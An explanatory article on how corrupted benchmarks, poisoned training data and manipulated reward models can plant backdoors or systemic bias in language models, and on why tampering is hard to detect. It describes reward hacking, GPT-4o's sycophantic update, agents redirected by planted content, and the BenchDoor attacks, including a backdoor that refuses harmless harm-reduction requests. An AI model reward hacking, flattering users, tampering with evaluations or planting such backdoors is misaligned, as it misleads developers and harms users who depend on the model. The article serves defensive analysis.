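# Corrupted benchmarks and manipulated reward models: how they bias AI systems and how tampering can be detected

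## How benchmarks and reward models shape a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers or tests that developers use to score and compare AI models. A reward model learns to give responses a numerical score, which developers use as the training signal for another model. Developers of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) rely on both at almost every stage of their work. Someone who tampers with either one can change how a model behaves without touching its code. Because many developers use the same public benchmarks and download the same reward models, the change can turn up in several products at once.

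Benchmarks are used to rank finished models, but they also affect which data goes into a model. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that developers look for training data that will raise their benchmark scores. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, offers an unusually full public record of how this happens. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the training data, the intermediate versions and the reasons for many of their choices. The models have either 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

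### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of prompts, a reference answer or a set of tests for each prompt, and a scorer, which is the code or model that turns an output into a score. Publishers often divide the prompts into a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which developers should keep out of training so that it measures performance on unseen prompts. The MATH benchmark of competition problems, for instance, has a training split of 7,500 problems.

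The type of scorer depends on the task. For mathematics, a short program can standardize an answer's notation and compare it with the reference. For code, the scorer runs the submitted program against test cases. Open-ended conversation has no single right answer, so benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use a judge model, which is a language model that serves as the scorer.

A score therefore depends on the scorer as well as the model. Ettinger and colleagues trained trial models on data that contained special formatting markers for chat. The models printed the markers in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scorer could no longer find the answer in the output. Scores also vary by chance. Across 14 models with three runs each, scores on the science benchmark GPQA had an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points,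 compared with 0.2 for the general-knowledge test MMLU, so a one-point gain on GPQA may be noise.

### From pretraining to release

The table shows the main stages in making Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family. A token is a word or part of a word, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

| Stage | What the team chose | What it consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, up to 5.9 trillion tokens | The share of each source and topic in the text | Benchmark scores of many very small models |
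| Midtraining, 100 billion tokens | Which specialised datasets to add | Score changes in short trial runs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Which examples to include, which checkpoint to keep | A second benchmark suite and some informal questions |
| Preference training | Which pairs to use, how many, which checkpoint to keep | The same suite and informal questions |
| Reinforcement learning | Which responses to reinforce | Rule-based checks, test cases and a judge model |
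| Release | Which version to publish, and with what claims | Scores beside those of rival models |

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Testing different mixtures of text at full size would cost far too much, so one team trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters and its own mixture, and scored them on a benchmark suite. For each task, the team fitted a formula that predicts the score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software text than the web naturally does. When the team switched to a suite that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure chose a different mixture that favoured the ability being tested.

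This stage measured how well each small model predicted the text of the reference answers. A widespread enough change to those answers could therefore shift the mixture before the large model's training began.

Midtraining is a shorter stage on more specialised data, and benchmark scores come close to deciding which datasets are used in it. To test a candidate dataset, the team typically mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, continued training on the mixture, and measured the change in scores. For mathematics, it considered 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. Some of the data it kept was derived from a benchmark. The team generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 in the MATH training split, and a trial run on them raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. This is a legitimate use of a training split, but it means that anything a benchmark's publisher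 puts into the split can reach a model in a hundred rewritten versions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on examples of good responses. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model at four different learning rates, picked the checkpoints with the best benchmark scores, and asked each candidate a series of informal questions before deciding. These questions provided a check that did not rely on a published scorer. The team kept a weighted average of two checkpoints.

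Later stages of training use comparisons or rewards. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give higher scores to the kind of response the labels favour. The policy is the model that developers train to earn a higher reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses. The model being trained, called the policy, then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard form uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

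Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses a fixed set of pairs and, as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, needs no new responses from the model during training.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks each response, such as by comparing its answer with a reference answer or running its code against tests. Training then reinforces the responses that pass.

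Olmo 3 Think went through DPO and then reinforcement learning. For DPO, the team built 200,000 preference pairs without having people choose the better response. The preferred response came from Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected one from the far smaller and weaker Qwen3 0.6B. In the reinforcement learning stage, only part of the reward was strictly verifiable. Programs checked mathematics, code and whether the model followed precise instructions, but Qwen3 32B scored general chat responses between 0 and 1.

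Other developers use a learned reward model at this point. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes taking the reward for open-ended responses from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model from outside the project. The developers released the checkpoint from the 29th iteration of training against that reward, so an error in the reward model would have directly affected the released version.

Developers use benchmark scores to show the public how good a model is when they release it. After publishing Olmo 3 Think 32B, its developers continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, rose by 20 points, while the AlpacaEval score fell by about five. Whether Olmo 3.1 is the better model depends on how much weight each benchmark is given, and a corrupted benchmark could make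 either model look better. Similarly, if a developer makes release conditional on a safety score, a faulty scorer can lead it to release a model that should have been held back.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of the dataset that the attacker has altered. Many attackers aim for a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a topic or a layout.

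Suppose a travel company trains an assistant on 10,000 questions and answers, and a prankster alters 200 of them. Each altered question mentions a lighthouse, and its answer ends with a weather forecast. The poisoning rate is 2 percent, and the trigger is the mention of a lighthouse. After training, the assistant answers ordinary questions normally, so the company has little reason to suspect anything. To measure the backdoor, a researcher asks the assistant 100 new questions that mention a lighthouse. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 90 of the answers end with a forecast, the rate is 90 percent.

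Such a figure needs a baseline. If the assistant would have added a forecast to 15 of those answers without any tampering, the poisoning accounts for only 75 of the 90 points. Wu and colleagues define both measures for this reason. They also require that training on the altered data raise the developer's benchmark score. Conventional backdoor attacks instead try to leave ordinary performance unchanged, which helps to hide the backdoor but gives a developer no reason to adopt the data.

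### Systemic bias, and other reasons for a wrong score

An attacker can also bias a model's behaviour in general, without using a trigger. Such a bias is systemic when it is consistent and many models share it, either because they learned from the same faulty source or because developers used that source to select them.

Bias in a scorer differs from random error because it is consistent. Suppose a scorer grades 1,000 responses and gets 50 wrong. If the mistakes are random, they slightly weaken the training signal on every subject and partly cancel out. If they all fall on the only responses that mention a certain company, the scorer is still right 95 percent of the time, but everything the policy learns about that company from these scores is wrong.

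Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using graders that differed in price and accuracy. Graders that agreed more closely with a strong reference judge did not consistently produce better models, and two low-cost ways of choosing a grader averaged 1 to 3 points below the best one. Ordinary grading mistakes may therefore do little harm to overall performance. It would be rash to assume the same of deliberate mistakes, because a narrow bias is hard to see in an average over many tasks.

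AI projects can share a source of bias without any bad intent. Qwen models rewrote part of Olmo 3's mathematical text, wrote many of its reasoning examples, supplied both sides of its preference pairs and judged its chat responses. The reward model behind Rufus-Air also builds on Qwen3, so a bias in the Qwen family could reach both projects. To limit inherited habits, Ettinger and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that mentioned other model developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values to excess. An inherited bias could be social, meaning the unequal treatment of groups of people, but it could just as well favour one supplier's products or a careless style of programming.

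Many wrong scores are accidental. Benchmark authors make mistakes in their questions and reference answers. Wu and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created and later revised after an internal review found errors.

Contamination, the presence of test items or rewritten versions of them in training data, is also usually an accident. When the Olmo 3 team searched its midtraining data, it found complete test or validation splits. Much of the leaked material was in existing public collections such as Flan, which was built from benchmark questions. Scores on the reading benchmark DROP fell substantially after the team removed the overlap, although some of the decline may reflect the loss of more than 60,000 DROP training examples. GSM8K had leaked completely, but training on the cleaned data gave a higher score on it.

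In reward hacking, the model being trained scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward or test instead of doing the task. When the Olmo 3 team ran reinforcement learning on checkable instructions alone, the model improved on those instructions but got worse at open-ended chat. Training on a mixture that included judged chat responses kept both scores up, and the team suspects that the mixture prevented some reward hacking.

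In deliberate corruption, unlike all of these, a person or an agent has chosen the error to serve a purpose. It is hard to tell from a score whether an error was deliberate. A public collection accidentally brought a whole test split into Olmo's data, and a poisoned one could have entered the same way.

### Who could tamper, and what they can reach

A dataset publisher writes the prompts and the reference answers and may control the training split, the test split or both. Wu and colleagues point out that a publisher can also leave the benchmark alone and offer a separate training set as a way to score higher on it. Publishers cannot force anyone to use their data, and the study did not measure whether higher scores would lead real developers to adopt a poisoned set.

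An annotator labels preference pairs or writes example responses, and can tamper only with the items in their own batch. Swapping the labels on selected pairs is a well-studied attack that leaves the text of the responses unchanged. An annotator who cannot edit the prompts would have to use a trigger that already occurs in them. In projects like Olmo 3, other models now do much of this work, so the opportunity to tamper has passed to whoever controls those models.

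A training platform stores the data and runs the computation, so its operator could access the rewards, the scorer and the model itself. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used a commercial cloud service to run the code that its policy wrote and so compute the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a trustworthy provider in its experiments but cites work on decentralised training in which untrusted computers generated the responses and could poison the result.

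An insider at the developer can alter a decision directly, without having to get bad data accepted, if they have permission to edit the scorer, replace the reward model or change which benchmarks count towards an average. Such an edit may look like routine maintenance. The Olmo 3 team dropped one benchmark, BoolQ, and removed another, CruxEval, from its average because the scores were too noisy to guide decisions. The team's reasons were statistically sound, but a dishonest insider could use the same reasons to justify tampering.

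An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, may hold similar permissions if a developer uses it to clean data, write tests or grade outputs. It could tamper with this work on its own or because someone else has steered it. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) reviews studies in which attackers redirected agents by planting content in their memory, their knowledge bases or material they encountered while working. An outsider who can only publish a document may therefore be able to use an insider's access through such an agent.

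These positions can also combine. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data and the preference data of Llama-3 8B and of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same trigger at both stages. When they poisoned 2 percent of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data and left the preference data clean, RLHF brought the attack success rate close to zero. When they also flipped 5 percent of the preference pairs, the backdoor returned in the larger models, although flipped pairs alone had very little effect. A developer who audits each supplier separately could clear both and still end up with a compromised model.

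## Why a tampered test can make bad behaviour look normal

A developer who releases a model because it passed a safety test assumes that the test includes the situations in which the model might misbehave. The developer also assumes that the reference answers are right, that the scorer detects bad responses, that the pass mark reflects a sound idea of normal behaviour, and that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. An accident can make any of these assumptions false, but someone who tampers with the test can choose which one, and can hide one particular behaviour while leaving every other result accurate.

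A hypothetical bank is about to release a customer assistant that recommends one high-fee fund whenever a customer mentions retirement. The bank has a test of 1,000 questions about money, each with a reference answer, and a judge model that grades the responses.

The simplest way to hide the behaviour is to leave questions about retirement out of the test. A reviewer who checks the remaining questions one by one will find nothing wrong with them.

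Someone could instead keep the retirement questions and rewrite the reference answers to recommend the fund. The assistant then scores higher because it misbehaves, and an honest rival loses points. Wu and colleagues have already written test sets whose reference answers endorse the attacker's behaviour, and Roesner and Kohno have written programming tests that only insecure code can pass (*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, 2026).

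A corrupted scorer would be even harder to notice. If someone tells the judge model to grade arithmetic and courtesy and ignore the choice of product, the bank still sees a full set of retirement questions, sensible reference answers and a high score.

Bad behaviour can also look normal when the test is intact but the models used for comparison are biased. The bank might accept any assistant that recommends the fund about as often as the average of five others on the market. If four of those learned from the same biased reward model and recommend it in 30 percent of retirement conversations, while the fifth never does, the average is 24 percent. A new assistant that recommends it 28 percent of the time then looks ordinary. Comparing a model with its own earlier version has the same weakness, because a backdoor present in both versions doesn't show up as a difference. The new version's own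 attack success rate would reveal the backdoor.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is bad given that it passed a test. In this illustrative example, 5 percent of models like the bank's hide a bad behaviour. An untampered test catches the behaviour 90 percent of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of good models.

Out of 10,000 models, 500 hide the behaviour. The test passes 50 of these and 9,025 of the other 9,500. A model that passes therefore has a 50 in 9,075 chance of hiding the behaviour, or about 0.55 percent, which is about a ninth of the original 5 percent risk.

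The calculation changes if there is also a 20 percent chance that someone has tampered with the test so that it cannot catch the behaviour. The tampered test still fails 5 percent of models, whether they are good or bad. Of the 500 bad models, 400 take an intact test and 40 of them pass, while 100 take a tampered test and 95 of them pass. That makes 135 bad models among the 9,160 that passed, or about 1.5 percent. The tampered test let through 95 of those 135, even though only one in five bad models took it.

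A second test is less useful if one person could have corrupted both. If each test has an independent 20 percent chance of being corrupt, passing both lowers the probability that a model is bad to about 0.42 percent. If the tests share a source, such as a publisher or a judge model, the probability falls only to about 1.1 percent, because the 95 bad models that passed one tampered test then take another, and about 90 of them pass again.

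| Passes in a row | Tests certainly honest | Each test may be corrupt independently | All tests share one source that may be corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.42% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 0.12% | 1.0% |

If the tests share a source, the probability that the bank's model is bad cannot fall below 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95), or about 1.04 percent, however many tests the model passes. Good and bad models pass a corrupt source's tests equally often, so if the source is corrupt, further passes provide no evidence about which kind the bank has.

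A long run of perfect results can be a bad sign. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They assumed that 1 percent of line-ups are biased line-ups, in which 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 percent, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. Beyond a certain point, each extra witness who agrees lowers that probability, because unanimity becomes a sign of a biased line-up.

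The bank would see a similar effect if the tampered tests passed every model. An untampered test fails a good model about 5 percent of the time, so 30 passes in a row would be suspicious. If the tests shared a source, the probability of a hidden behaviour would rise from about 1.2 percent after two passes to about 2.8 percent after 30.

The chance of tampering may be well below 20 percent. If it is 1 percent, a single pass is worth almost as much as on an honest test, leaving a 0.60 percent probability of bad behaviour instead of 0.55 percent. But even a 1 percent chance matters when a developer needs to be very sure. Three passes on honest tests would bring the probability down to 0.006 percent. If there is a 1 percent chance that the tests share a corrupt source, the probability can't fall below about 0.05 percent, which is more than eight times as high.

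*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about estimates of catastrophic risk. An expert's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe X assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed). In the paper's example, a report estimates the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the full probability is just over one in a million. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. The paper sets aside deliberate fraud, which makes the problem worse because an attacker will want the test to give the wrong result in exactly the cases where the model is bad.

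### Why an average score hides a rare behaviour

A 90 percent chance of catching the behaviour is optimistic if the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all produce good responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in n such prompts can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

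For 1,000 clean responses, the limit is 0.3 percent. An assistant that answers 10 million questions a day could still misbehave 30,000 times a day without contradicting the test. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean responses.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to a scorer. If it detects only one bad response in ten, 1,000 clean results put the upper limit on the true rate of bad responses at 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

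The limit also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the sample. If customers mention retirement in 1 conversation out of 50, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 such conversations, and the bank assistant's bad behaviour will almost certainly show up. If someone has removed those conversations from the test, even a million clean responses put no limit on what the assistant does when retirement comes up. A random sample can also miss a rare trigger. One that occurs in 1 out of 100,000 prompts has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000.

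Even when the trigger appears in a test, averaging can hide the result. If five questions out of 1,000 contain it and the model fails all five, the overall score drops by only half a percentage point. On a noisy benchmark such as GPQA, chance can move a score by more than that, so a developer would have no reason to investigate. Breaking the score down by subject might show that the model failed all five, if the developer had thought to separate those questions.

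In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast misbehaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They estimated the probability that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries rises. The method should help with behaviour that some prompts make slightly more likely and others much more likely. Backdoors are harder to forecast because the model may show no trace of one on any prompt without the trigger, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

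### How honest errors give cover

Leading benchmarks contain so many accidental errors that a deliberate one would hardly stand out. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but in May 2026 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a higher final count, recording that the 12 June update addressed errors in 42 percent of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

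SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, asks a model to fix bugs in real software and runs tests on the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company picked because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious faults. That share applies only to this difficult subset, but the faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark. An earlier clean-up, in which three experts reviewed every problem, had missed these faults.

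OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents working under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers identified 249.

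All of this was accidental. The SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, whose contributors wrote the tests to check one specific change and had no benchmark in mind. Many of these tests check for details that the task description doesn't mention. In one case, working solutions failed because they didn't use the function name the tests required.

If someone altered ten tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the altered tasks would sit among roughly 220 that are broken by accident, so fewer than 5 percent of the broken tasks would be deliberate. An auditor who found an altered task would probably repair or remove it, but would have little reason to ask who wrote it or what else that person changed, because an accident would be a plausible explanation. Someone could also tamper with a benchmark during a large revision, since one more changed answer would attract little attention in an update that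 corrects 135 problems.

The audits were also better at finding some kinds of error than others. OpenAI looked for faults in SWE-bench Verified among problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where overly strict tests show up. Tests that accept bad work, the kind of fault an attacker would create to let insecure code pass, are more likely to be among the 362 problems outside the audit. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for tests that pass incomplete fixes, but its two review methods disagreed widely about how common they were. The agents' review put the figure at 4.1 percent of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers' review put it at 9.4 percent, or about 69.

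A test that is too strict can also be misleading. OpenAI measures programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. If the tests reject correct solutions, the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer gives for believing a model is safe.

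### Learning from a corrupt reward

The same difficulty arises when the test also trains the model. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed it mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, several years before developers began to train chat assistants on reward models. In their theory, an agent moves between situations, or states. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes only C(R(s)), where C is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

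They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knows the environment. They first show that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption is reversed so that the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it must act the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a strategy that earns 80 points out of 100 in one earns 20 in the other. The robot likewise cannot tell from its observations whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one it gets for baking a cake.

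To learn anything, the agent needs some assumption about what the corruption can look like, and a limit on its amount is not enough. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which only a few states were corrupt, most states were rewarding and the agent could move freely. An agent that knew about the possible corruption and tried to maximise the true reward still did almost as badly as possible, because it could observe a state's reward only from within that state and so nothing contradicted a false reading.

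The agent can learn again when it can check a state from outside. The robot, for example, might leave the shower and ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states if it doesn't know which are safe. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough, because at least two of them will be correct.

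This works only while the corrupt sources are a minority. If all the sources are corrupt in the same way, having more of them does not help the agent, just as repeated tests from one corrupt publisher never brought the bank below 1.04 percent. Developers should therefore count sources by who could corrupt them. Ten benchmarks that use the same judge model count as one source for any bias in that judge. The exact threshold of 2q does not apply in practice because the theorem assumes that all correct observations agree, whereas real benchmarks are noisy and measure different things.

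Everitt and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for an agent that has no second source. The agent picks at random from all the states with a high observed reward, instead of going to the one with the highest. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who always releases the checkpoint with the top score does the opposite, so a single inflated score can determine which model the public gets.

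### Developers have other evidence

A developer might reply that nobody releases a model based on one test. Companies compare many benchmarks, ask experts to try the model, run trials with a small group of users and watch for complaints after release. Someone who has altered one public dataset has not touched the rest. These checks are a good defence against tampering with a single benchmark, as the fall from 1.5 to 0.42 percent after one independent check suggests. They also work well for behaviour that is common in ordinary use, so the bank's staff would probably notice the fund within days.

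Agreement between different kinds of evidence is less convincing when they share a weakness. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Interconnects AI estimates that the company had around a hundred or more signals to check before release, including benchmarks, safety evaluations, expert testing and a trial with real users. OpenAI explained afterwards that its evaluations generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. It had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the user trial over these testers.

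This case involved no tampering, but it shows how many pieces of evidence can all miss the same problem. OpenAI believes that its changes to training had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the signals involved was feedback from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial before release also measured what users liked, so it was a poor test of a model that had learned to please them. The expert testers were a more independent source, but they were outnumbered.

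An attacker who could bias a widely used judge or reward model would deliberately create the same kind of agreement. Having many kinds of evidence protects a developer only to the extent that the developer knows which suppliers, datasets and judge models each result depends on, and takes a warning from an independent source seriously even when most scores are good.

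## Poisoned benchmark data that enters training

Besides producing misleading test scores, a corrupt benchmark can change the model itself if the developer trains on the benchmark's data or on data made to raise scores on it. Such data reaches training in several ways, most of them legitimate.

### How benchmark material gets into training

Other models have also trained on benchmark training splits, as Olmo 3 did with MATH. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the GSM8K training split among the midtraining data for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The models in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) trained on about 8,000 GSM8K problems and 100,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's auxiliary training split.

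Companies also sell training data by advertising how much it improves benchmark scores. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises "Published gains on public benchmarks", and the company lets some AI labs train on a full dataset first and pay only if their results improve. Mercor (2026) reports that training on 1,928 of its ready-made tasks raised Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's score from 16.11 to 27.29 percent on held-out tasks from APEX-Agents, the benchmark that the training tasks also belong to. Free datasets are promoted the same way. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) promotes an open collection of programming data by reporting that Qwen3 32B scored 59.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified after training on it.

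One altered dataset could reach several buyers. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks and their simulated environments. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, so buyers have good reason to accept data that their competitors also use.

Some suppliers produce both the test and the training data. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026) summarises a talk in which Sean Cai criticises suppliers who collect questions that current models get wrong, publish them as a difficult benchmark, and then sell data to improve scores on it. He complains that the scores may be a poor measure of performance on real work. Neither he nor any of these companies describes a planted backdoor, but such a supplier would control both the training data and the evidence that it works.

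Test items also get into training data. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some of the problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained, word for word, at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

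Rewritten test items are much harder to keep out. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that removing exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic examples derived from the test. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items that set the same task as a test item in different words, or that supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems they checked from the programming contest site CodeForces. Many of these matches are probably not leaks, since exercises such as flattening a nested list turn up in any large collection of code. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5 percent of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together removed only 0.57 percent of the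 MBPP matches.

Training on such rewrites raises benchmark scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by rewritten items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The rewrites covered only half of the benchmark, yet scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after the ordinary training. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the ordinary training lowered its score. A developer could therefore gain points from rewritten test items without knowing they were in the training data.

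### Choosing web text that resembles a benchmark

A benchmark can also influence pretraining even if none of its items are copied into the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, introduced benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects web documents by their similarity to benchmark items.

The researchers converted more than 14,000 benchmark items and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. They then ranked the sampled documents by their closeness to each item and scored each document by its best rank for any item. Finally, they trained a small classifier to predict which documents would score in the top 10 percent, ran it over the whole collection and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

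In experiments with more than 500 models, BETR matched the scores of strong existing methods with 35 to 55 percent of the computing power. The researchers selected the training text using only the benchmarks' training splits. Selecting it with test items instead barely changed the average score (62.4 rather than 62.3). A developer can therefore keep the test set strictly separate and still let the benchmark's publisher influence the training data.

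The choice of benchmarks also affected abilities that those benchmarks did not measure. Models with 7 billion parameters whose training text resembled ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten. But on a separate group of benchmarks they averaged 44.2, compared with 46.4 for models whose text resembled that group and 46.3 for models whose text passed an ordinary quality filter.

An attacker might exploit BETR by adding benchmark items on a chosen subject, because a document needs to be close to only one item to score well. Poisoned answers would not enter the training text this way, so the attacker would have to rely on existing web pages, or publish new ones and hope that the developer collected them. The Apple study did not test such an attack. The same weakness could affect *OPUS* (2026). This method gathers 30 million tokens of web text that closely resemble a benchmark's validation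 set, then uses samples of that text throughout training to choose which other data the model learns from next.

### BenchDoor's goals and scenarios

Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use the demand for higher scores to plant a backdoor. Their attack, BenchDoor, must both raise the developer's benchmark score and leave a working backdoor in the model. They measure these two goals with two differences:

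Δ_bench = Score(M_FT, B) − Score(M_base, B)

Δ_ASR = ASR(M_FT, T) − ASR(M_base, T)

M_FT is the model after training on the attacker's data, and M_base is the model the developer compares it with. B is the published benchmark, T is a set of new inputs containing the trigger, and ASR is the attack success rate. The attack succeeds if Δ_bench is above zero and ASR(M_FT, T) is high. Δ_ASR measures how much of that success rate is new.

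There are five scenarios, which differ in what the attacker controls and how the developer uses it. In the simplest, the attacker poisons a training set but not the benchmark's test set.

In three other scenarios, the attacker poisons the test set and the developer then trains on it in some form. The developer may train on the test items directly, on versions rewritten by a language model, or only on rewritten versions that differ enough from the originals. In the third scenario, a filter discards any rewritten item whose ROUGE-L similarity to any test item is 0.7 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

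In the remaining scenario, the attacker controls both sets, and the developer properly keeps them apart. The poisoned examples appear only in the training set, but the attacker adds the same cue to the ordinary items in both sets. In the multiple-choice task, for example, the wording of the instruction reveals the position of the right answer. The model learns this shortcut, which raises its test score, along with the backdoor.

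A secret test set would prevent only some of these attacks. The developer has to see the test items to train on them or rewrite them, but needs only a score in the other two scenarios.

### The experiments

Wu and colleagues used three tasks. In MMLU, the trigger was a particular style of labelling the answer options, and the backdoored model chose the first option whether or not it was right. In TweetEval Sentiment, where a model labels social media posts as positive, neutral or negative, the trigger was any post about AI, which the backdoored model labelled negative. FalseReject checks whether models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Its triggers were harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs, which the backdoored model refused. This last backdoor could do real damage by turning away people looking for support.

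The training sets contained 20,000 examples for MMLU, 10,000 for TweetEval and 13,300 for FalseReject. The poisoning rates were 5, 10 and 2 percent, or 1,000, 1,000 and 266 examples. The low rate for FalseReject is a little misleading because 12,000 of its examples were general instruction data that the attacker had not touched. About one in five of the remaining 1,300 was poisoned, so a developer who read through that smaller set would have a fair chance of noticing the poisoning.

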